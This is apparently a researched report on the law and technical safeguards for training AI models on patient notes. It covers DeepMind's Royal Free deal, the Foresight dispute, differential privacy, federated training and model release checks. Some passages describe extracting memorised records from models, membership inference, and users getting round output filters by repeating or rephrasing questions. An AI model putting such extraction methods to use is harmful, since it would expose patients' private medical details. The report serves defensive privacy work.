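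Opting out of "data sharing" does not prevent AI training on anonymous records, though a patient could easily assume that it does. Patients can react strongly when they distrust the company involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which the minister, James Frith, attributed to mistrust of Palantir, an American data company.

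### Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015, the Royal Free London hospital trust agreed to send Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient might have acute kidney injury. The records covered about five years and included blood tests, diagnoses and emergency visits, so they could reveal matters such as HIV, overdoses and abortions. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and used no machine learning.

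The trust argued that it had patients' implied consent because the app was for their direct care. Kidney injury can develop quickly, and the trust could not know in advance who would need an alert. This argument was reasonable for using the finished app on the wards, but the trust had first sent the records to test whether the app worked safely, and most of those patients were not in hospital. The National Data Guardian concluded that testing was not direct care, so the trust could not rely on implied consent.

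In July 2017, after a year-long investigation, the ICO ruled that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reports. The ICO found that the trust had not told patients enough, that patients would not have expected this use, and that the trust had not shown why a test needed 1.6 million records. Because the trust lacked a valid basis for satisfying the duty of confidence, the ICO considered the processing unlawful under data protection law too.

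The ICO did not fine the trust. The trust promised to find a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful. It drew on *Source Informatics* and gave more weight to the conscience of health professionals than to the distinction between direct care and other uses.

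That approach gives hospitals some flexibility when they introduce tools for their own wards, but it helps developers of general-purpose models much less.

### Why the patients could not sue together

Andrew Prismall, one of the Royal Free patients, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million, using a procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the "same interest" in a claim without each having to join. He claimed misuse of private information. A representative claim under data protection law had become very difficult after *Lloyd v Google* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required proof of damage to individuals under the law then in force.

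In *Prismall v Google* (2024), the Court of Appeal upheld the decision to strike out a claim brought on behalf of 1.6 million patients, because it could not say that every one of them had a realistic claim to a reasonable expectation of privacy and more than trivial harm. To avoid examining each patient's medical history, Prismall's lawyers had to rely on facts that applied to all of them. The claim was therefore only as strong as the weakest individual case, perhaps that of somebody who had visited the hospital once for a minor problem, left little sensitive information there and suffered no distress. Some patients had also discussed their treatment publicly.

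The Court accepted that medical information is normally private, but held that a particular patient's circumstances can mean it is not. It did not decide that the transfer was lawful, so a woman whose record described an abortion might still have a good claim. She would have to bring it herself, or join others who were each prepared to prove their facts, and the damages might be small compared with the legal costs. A hospital in England therefore has more reason to fear the regulator than a single claim on behalf of all its patients.

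### Foresight

The largest British test of these rules involves Foresight, a clinical foundation model that predicts medical events. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London built it on Llama 2, Meta's openly available language model. An earlier version used data from two NHS trusts, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025).

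The national project began in 2023. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the researchers trained the model in the NHS's Secure Data Environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records contained more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, such as diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, instead gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The model used coded data, though the team hoped to add clinicians' notes.

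GP practices had supplied some of the data to the NHS under a pandemic-era direction that allowed its use only for Covid-19 purposes.

#### The GPs object

The researchers announced the project in May 2025. That month, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of GPs wrote to NHS England questioning whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the BMA's David Wrigley said GPs had not known that Covid data was used to train the model. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

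NHS England paused the project in early June while its data protection officer carried out a review. It defended the project's safeguards in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The researchers had a data sharing agreement, which a GP advisory group had reviewed. Only approved researchers could work in the environment, and NHS staff would check any results before they were exported. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

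The researchers also had a good scientific reason for using the whole population. Chris Tomlinson of UCL argues in an account from King's College London that a model meant to help all patients needs training data on all of them, including minority groups and people with rare diseases. An opt-in study would probably have missed many of those people.

#### medConfidential's case

The campaign group medConfidential took its case to the ICO in July 2025 in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). The case was mainly against Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre had arranged the researchers' access. The group argued that HDR UK had approved Foresight under a broad agreement from 2020, although the project went well beyond Covid. NHS England's usual advisers had not reviewed Foresight, and the public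 register of data uses did not describe it.

medConfidential also rejected the description of the data as anonymous. NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but each patient's medical events remained linked. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children would almost certainly single her out, and anyone who recognised her could read the rest of her record. The British Heart Foundation nevertheless called the data "anonymous".

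Whether the national opt-out should have applied also depended on Foresight's purpose. The collection excluded patients who had registered an opt-out with their GP, but NHS England relied on the pandemic exception and did not apply the national opt-out. medConfidential accepted that exception for genuine Covid research. If Foresight was not Covid research, patients who had registered a national opt-out had a serious grievance.

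#### What the minutes show

NHS England and medConfidential may both be right about the review by GPs. The 12 June 2025 minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) show that the GP advisory group discussed the broad agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight started two years later, so the group could have reviewed the agreement without knowing that anyone would use it to train a language model.

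At that June meeting, the data advisers examined eight other projects waiting under the agreement and supported four, so medConfidential exaggerated when it complained that they had rejected a majority. They judged each project by whether Covid was central to the work. On that test, they did not support a study of dental visits to emergency departments, but they did support a study of stroke and dementia, even though one of its aims was to improve risk prediction. They wanted that study to concentrate on Covid.

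Foresight was not one of the eight. A version limited to Covid's effects on health might have passed, but a model that could predict any of 40,000 types of event would have been harder to justify, particularly since NHS England lists expanding "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim.

#### The regulator's response

The fullest public account of the ICO's conclusions is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, an opponent of the project. According to this account, the BMA had already complained when medConfidential briefed the ICO, and HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO agreed that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. medConfidential also writes that the ICO found a failure to follow NHS England's rules.

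The investigation report does not appear to be public, as medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) notes. In September 2025, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to the log entry for the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). It is therefore hard to tell whether the ICO considered the duty of confidence in any depth.

The researchers described their work in a preprint in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and tested predictions of direct and indirect Covid outcomes. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential takes this as proof that the earlier publicity had no evidence behind it. That criticism is fair when applied to NHS England's claim that the model "demonstrates significant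 potential benefits", but less fair to the original announcement, which mostly described what the model could do in future.

medConfidential also argues that the preprint exposes HDR UK as the real decision-maker, because it tells people seeking the data to contact the charity first. A contact address proves little. HDR UK's written procedure, under which its own board approved or rejected projects, is better evidence. The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about the preprint.

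In February 2026, the health secretary issued new directions that allow wider research with the pandemic GP data. This sharing requires explicit consent from the patient or on the patient's behalf (NHS England, 2026). According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, a consultee can advise on taking part for someone who lacks the capacity to decide. The directions would not help Foresight, because its 57 million patients never gave such consent.

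#### Did Foresight breach confidence?

NHS England has a respectable argument under *Source Informatics* that it did not breach confidence. A few approved researchers saw coded events in a secure environment, and the model never left it. The risk to any patient's privacy was low, even if the records remained personal data under the UK GDPR. Tests on a smaller model trained on coded records also found very little memorisation, though they do not show what Foresight retained.

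The purpose of the collection is a harder problem. The pharmacists in *Source Informatics* could choose whether to take part, whereas a legal direction required GP practices to supply the pandemic data, for Covid purposes only. English courts have held that a public body may generally use information obtained under compulsory powers only for the purposes of those powers. If Foresight went beyond the Covid purpose, good security would not remedy that.

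The GPs' reaction also matters if the test is a reasonable professional's conscience. Their two main bodies objected publicly, although mostly because nobody had told them and they doubted that the process was proper. NHS England might have avoided some of those objections by consulting the two bodies in 2023.

### Commercial research under the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier for companies to rely on the research provisions of data protection law. It defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not. The definition includes technological development. The House of Lords voted to add a public interest requirement to the bill, but the Commons removed it. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026) reported in April that most of the Act's changes were in force.

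As in the EU, a controlled study would fit the definition more easily than routine retraining of a product. But the UK definition doesn't list independence or publication as conditions, so a secretive company is more likely to qualify under it than under the EDPB's draft guidance. The company must still apply data protection law's safeguards for research.

The Act leaves the duty of confidence unchanged. Its definition of scientific research applies to data protection law and does not alter the common law or the meaning of "medical research" in section 251. A company can therefore be doing scientific research under the UK GDPR while the hospital that sends it identifiable notes breaches its patients' confidence.

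The government also wants to change who decides on access. At present, each GP practice controls its patients' records (Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in March 2026 that the government would move towards national and regional decisions on secondary uses of all NHS data, using legislation where necessary (Ahmed (2026), in *General Practitioners*). A national body would owe patients a duty of confidence too, unless Parliament also set that duty aside.

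### The hospital group in England

If the group with 10 million notes is in England, its options look like this:

| The group's plan | UK GDPR | Duty of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send identifiable notes for a general-purpose model without consent or approval | Unlawful | Breach |
| Seek section 251 support for the same transfer | Needs a lawful basis and a health-data exception | Support unlikely |
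| De-identify the notes itself, then send them | Still needs legal grounds for preparing and sending them | Probably no breach if the notes are truly anonymous |
| Run a study on de-identified notes and keep the weights in a secure environment | The research exception is plausible | Little risk of breach if outsiders see no identifiable notes |

The Confidentiality Advisory Group would have good reason to oppose the transfer of identifiable notes, because developing a general-purpose chatbot is hard to describe as medical research and de-identified notes would serve the developer nearly as well. The group would be more likely to support a medical study in which an outside contractor had to see the original notes to remove the names. The national opt-out would then normally apply.

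If the group de-identifies the notes in-house, it does not need section 251 support, but it would be relying heavily on *Source Informatics*. A reasonable doctor would have good reason to object if they knew that good software could still miss half a million identifiers in the archive, and that the model might repeat some of them to strangers.

The group should put the plan to its doctors and its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, before it signs anything. It should also tell patients and honour their opt-outs, even if the law does not require this for anonymous notes. At the current national opt-out rate, the developer would lose the notes of about one patient in eighteen, and that small loss is worth accepting to avoid a dispute like the one that stopped Foresight.

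*Prismall* would not prevent Mrs Alvarez from suing if the finished model disclosed her diagnosis, and the other 199 patients whose records it exposed could bring their own claims alongside hers.

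## Which safeguards change the legal position, and at what cost?

A developer can try to stop a model from memorising patients' notes, or it can limit what people can get out of the model afterwards. The law may treat these safeguards very differently. If nobody can realistically extract a patient's data, the weights may be anonymous under the EDPB's test, in which case the GDPR no longer applies to them. But a developer still holds patient data if it leaves memorised passages in the weights and relies on a filter or a contract to protect them.

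### Removing copied text

Deduplication software looks for passages that clinicians have copied between a patient's notes and keeps one copy, so each passage appears less often in the training data.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repeating a personal detail in training data affects whether a model reproduces it. They fine-tuned four small models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between one and 50 times, then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it supplied the missing detail. In a test that used the same 50 details throughout, one model reproduced none after a single copy, 36% after five copies and 90% after ten. Another reproduced almost none after ten copies but 62% after 50, so a hospital cannot pick a number of copies that is safe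 for every model.

The result gives good reason to expect that deduplication would help with notes, although an email address is not a medical history. Deduplication takes little computing, and the model loses little information apart from some evidence of how long a symptom lasted. But it misses a good deal, because software that looks for matching passages won't detect that three nurses have described the same abortion in their own words. Most of the revealing, patient-specific passages memorised in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment also appeared in only one note.

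Deduplication helps show that a hospital has supplied no more data than the purpose requires, a limit that both HIPAA and the GDPR generally impose. It lowers the risk of a leak but does not show that the remaining risk is insignificant.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A training process A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

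**Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one extra note in the data can raise the probability of getting a particular trained model. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular note about Mrs Alvarez, from an addiction clinic, was in the training data. If ε is 2, studying the model can multiply the odds by at most e², or about 7.4, leaving δ aside. The neighbour's estimate can rise to about 7% at most, even if the neighbour has full access to the weights and uses an attack not yet invented. The maximum is about 80% if ε is 6, and more than 99% if ε is 10. The limit does not cover general patterns that the model learns from other patients.

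A large archive needs a very small δ. A program that published each note with a probability of one in 100,000 would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with a δ of 0.00001, yet it would publish about 100 of the hospital group's 10 million notes. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting δ at one divided by the square of the number of training records, or one in 100 trillion for the group.

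#### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns from each batch of notes. For each note, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which describes how to adjust the weights to predict that note better. The algorithm clips any gradient longer than a set limit, scaling it down to that length. With a limit of 1, for example, it would divide a gradient of length 4 by 4. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to adjust the weights. Because clipping caps each note's contribution, the noise can mask whether any one note was in the batch. Software tracks the total ε across training.

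Clipping without noise does not reliably prevent leaks. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, it delayed leaks in some models, but one model still revealed every detail that appeared 50 times. With clipping and noise at an ε of 5, the researchers recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts across the four models, and none when they sampled ten answers for each detail. Stronger attacks might succeed, and all four models were tiny by the standards of late 2026.

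#### What the noise costs

Dufour and Duncan (2025) provide the best evidence on clinical notes in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*. They trained models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from Boston. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Training method | ε | F1 |
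|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | No limit | 0.52 |
| Best private method | 6 | 0.33 |
| Best private method | 2 | 0.26 |

The private models scored between a third and a half lower than the ordinary model. Membership inference attacks on them did no better than chance, but attacks on the ordinary model did only slightly better. Training with the best method at an ε of 6 took 49 hours, compared with three hours without privacy. The models processed only about the first sixth of each summary, so all the scores might improve with the full text.

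Differential privacy can reduce performance much less on easier tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models to label abnormalities in chest X-ray reports. At an ε of 10, F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.90 for the same fine-tuning method without differential privacy and about 0.96 for full fine-tuning without it. But an ε of 10 guarantees very little privacy, and labelling a report as showing pneumonia is far simpler than writing about any illness a customer might ask about. *PrivMedChat* (2026) also reports a modest loss of performance for a medical chatbot, although its private models tended to choose the most common answer when tested on medical questions.

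Differential privacy makes rare facts the hardest to learn, because the noise it adds obscures a rare disease as much as a private detail. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data and had it write about the same topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims about AI products were correct. At an ε of 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% for a model that had never been trained on those articles. The models trained with differential privacy often invented facts instead of leaving them out. If the same happens with clinical notes, a developer would lose much of the benefit of training on them.

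Applying differential privacy to all of a model's training is harder still. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, this way at an ε of 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports no detected memorisation, but the model was about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. It answered 11% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without differential privacy.

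The hospital group needs the developer to protect only the notes, so the developer could train on them in one private stage and use ordinary training for the web pages and other data. Later training would not weaken the guarantee as long as it did not use the notes or anything else derived from them. If the developer reused the notes in ordinary fine-tuning, the guarantee would no longer cover them. VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy protection, it revealed 46% of the details that appeared 50 times.

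### Protecting a patient with fifty notes

In most of these studies, the privacy guarantee covers one training record at a time, but a patient cares about everything the model learned from her whole medical record. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and if the same sequence appears twice in the training data, each copy counts separately.

Under the simplest rule that Chua and colleagues give, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a person with k records. At an ε of 2 per note, a patient with fifty notes has an ε of 100. The factor e^100 has 44 digits, so the formal guarantee gives that patient no protection. Even a patient with ten notes, the average in the hospital group's archive, would have an ε of 20. To bring the fifty-note patient's ε down to 2, the developer would have to set ε at 0.04 per note and add far more noise. The patient's δ also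 grows with each extra note.

More precise calculations give a lower ε than the simple rule, and actual attacks may fail even when ε is too high to guarantee much protection. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing even when a detail appeared 50 times, for which the simple rule would give an ε of 250. But a regulator who sees an ε of 2 in a developer's report should ask whether it applies to a single note or to all of a patient's notes, because chronically ill people have the most notes and often the most sensitive ones.

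A developer can protect all of a patient's notes together by limiting how many each patient contributes, or by averaging the gradients from a patient's notes and clipping the average. Chua and colleagues tested both methods on small models, using data that included Enron emails, and counted each sender as one person. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity rose from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 at an ε of 8 and 35.2 at an ε of 1. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, and lower ε means stronger privacy.

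Even protecting each patient as one unit doesn't fully protect people who appear in someone else's record. If the notes of three children describe their father's alcoholism, protecting each child this way still leaves three records that mention him.

### Training at the hospital

In federated training, the developer sends its model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own notes and sends back the changes to the weights, which a central server combines into the next version. The notes never leave the hospitals, so nobody can steal them from the developer.

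The changes to the weights can still leak information because the hospital calculates them from its notes. Researchers have reconstructed pieces of training text from such changes. Encryption can let the server see only the total of all the hospitals' changes, but this does not protect a single hospital group, because its own changes would be the total. The finished model can also memorise a note wherever the training takes place.

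Like training in a secure environment, this suits small models much better than frontier ones.

Federated training mainly improves security, and it lets the hospital avoid handing over the original notes. It does not make building the developer's product count as hospital operations under HIPAA or as research under the GDPR. If the weights that leave the hospital contain patient information, the hospital has still disclosed it. Adding differential privacy at the patient level would address that problem but reduce accuracy, as described above.

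### Synthetic notes

A hospital could instead train a model to write synthetic notes and give the developer only those, so the developer would receive no real patient's notes. The hospital could search the synthetic notes for passages copied from real ones before sending them, which is much easier than searching a model's weights for copied text.

Synthetic notes can still contain text memorised from the real notes used to train the model that writes them. In an early study, *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, Melamud and Shivade (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained the model with and without a particular note and found the word in that note whose probability changed most. A large change means the note strongly influenced the model. Because each comparison requires training another model, they tested a sample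 of only 30 notes.

The hospital could make the generator differentially private, and the synthetic notes would then carry the same guarantee, but their quality may be poor. Dufour and Duncan's classifier reached an F1 of about 0.22 when trained on private synthetic notes, compared with 0.52 when trained on real ones. Relaxing ε from 2 to 6 made almost no difference, which suggests that the generator had failed to capture the information needed for classification.

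A regulator should not treat synthetic notes as anonymous just because a computer wrote them. If the generator had no formal privacy guarantee, the hospital should remove identifiers from the real notes first, then search the synthetic notes for long passages that match the real ones and for rare combinations of events. Those steps would support an expert's finding under HIPAA that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. An EU hospital would still need a legal ground for using the real notes to train the generator.

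### Checking a model before it leaves

Secure research environments in the UK, often called trusted research environments, have done much of the practical work on releasing trained models. Checking a model is still difficult, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls it "very much a specialist activity".

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a set of free software tools. Before training, the tools warn researchers about settings that are likely to make a model memorise records. After training, they attack the model. One attack assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows which records were used for training and which were held back. It uses both groups to learn how the model's answers differ between them. Another attack removes one value from a patient's record and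 checks whether the model can fill it in correctly more often for patients in the training data than for others.

These tests suit models that predict a result from a table. SACRO-ML has built-in support for models such as decision trees and simple neural networks. The missing-value attack tries every possible value in turn, which is impossible with a paragraph of free text. A language model also needs tests that try to extract notes. Noor and colleagues found that membership inference scores poorly predicted which details a model would reveal. One attack recognised training data very well in some of their models but was barely better than chance at identifying the details that leaked.

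Secure environments differ in what they allow:

- Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) requires SACRO-ML checks, after which staff may release a model, ask for changes or refuse.
- HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a risk assessment followed by a technical review, and reserves the right to refuse release.
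- UK LLC, which links data from long-running population studies, does not let researchers bring in pretrained models or take any AI model out. It reviewed this policy in May 2026 and expects to relax the rule on bringing models in.

UK LLC's policy is the safest, but it would rule out continued pretraining. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible system. It sorts projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do, and assigns each of its 28 recommendations to a role, such as researcher or environment operator. A model trained on clinical notes and meant for the public would presumably need the strictest checks.

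Passing such checks is useful evidence under the EDPB's test, and it could help satisfy the EU health-data rules that will let only non-personal data leave a secure environment. But the checks cover only the attacks that somebody tried, and they are most convincing if the staff who run them do not work for the developer.

### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user receives it. It might block anything that looks like a medical record number, or any passage that matches a training note. Filters are cheap and can stop a known leak the day someone reports it. They also block some harmless answers, such as those that mention a disease that shares a patient's name.

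A filter that blocks copied passages leaves the memorised text in the weights, and Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that users may get round it by asking repeatedly or changing their questions. The model may also paraphrase a note that the filter stops it from quoting. To recognise copied passages, the developer must keep the notes or some coded version of them, which conflicts with a promise to delete everything after training.

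A filter can reduce the chance of a leak through ordinary questions, but it does not protect against anyone who can examine the weights directly. The EDPB's test covers both routes, so a developer should not offer a filter as its main evidence of anonymity.

### What a regulator could accept

No US, EU or UK rule treats a model as anonymous because its developer used a particular technique, and none sets an acceptable ε. The most persuasive case for anonymity would combine patient-level differential privacy, at a low ε and a very small δ, with attacks on the finished model by independent testers. The differential privacy guarantee covers untried attacks, and the tests can reveal mistakes in how the developer applied it. A regulator could reasonably accept this combination as evidence that the risk is insignificant. Under HIPAA, an expert could rely on the same evidence when assessing what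 customers might learn.

Strong test results without differential privacy could be enough for a small model trained on coded records, where researchers have found very little memorisation. They would be less convincing for a large language model trained on notes, because it can be queried in so many more ways. Deduplication, federated training and filters would count in the developer's favour, but none shows how much the weights retain.

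Differential privacy does not excuse an unlawful transfer either. It limits what the model reveals, but the developer can still read its copy of the notes. If the hospital has left a patient's name in a file, the file fails Safe Harbor even if the model is trained with differential privacy.

### Three ways to release the hospital group's model

If the developer's model still reveals parts of 200 patients' records to anyone who enters the right appointment details, the consequences depend heavily on how the developer releases the model.

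| | Inside the hospital only | Through a monitored API | As open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can question it | Authorised staff | Any customer, subject to limits | Anyone, without limits |
| Do filters help? | Yes | Yes, but customers may get round them | No, because users can remove them |
| After a new leak | The hospital can switch it off | The developer can withdraw it, but not the answers it has already given | Nobody can recall the copies |
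| Legal position in the EU | The hospital needs a legal ground for using the model | The developer also needs a ground for holding the weights and selling access | Publication would disclose patient data, and users may take on duties too |
| Value to the developer | Low | High | Depends on its business |

Keeping the model inside the hospital is the easiest option to defend, provided the developer doesn't keep a copy. The hospital would still have to limit which staff can use the model, since a receptionist has no reason to learn from it about a patient's abortion.

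Monitoring an API works best against someone who sends thousands of questions to collect as many records as possible. A husband who knows his wife's appointment details could ask a single question about her that looks much like a clinician's, and he would have his answer before anyone read the log. The developer should therefore stop the model from revealing patient records before offering the API.

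Releasing a model's weights openly requires the strongest evidence of anonymity. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a compromise, similar to PhysioNet's, that gives the weights only to people licensed to use the underlying records. This would not suit a mass-market product.

The group should refuse to let the developer release this model through an API or as open weights. If the developer wants to try again, it could remove the copied text, limit the notes used from each patient, and train on them in a single stage with patient-level differential privacy. It should first test this in a small comparison study like the one suggested for the group's ethics board. If the noise added for privacy removes most of the improvement gained by training on the notes, neither side has much reason to put a million patients' records at risk.
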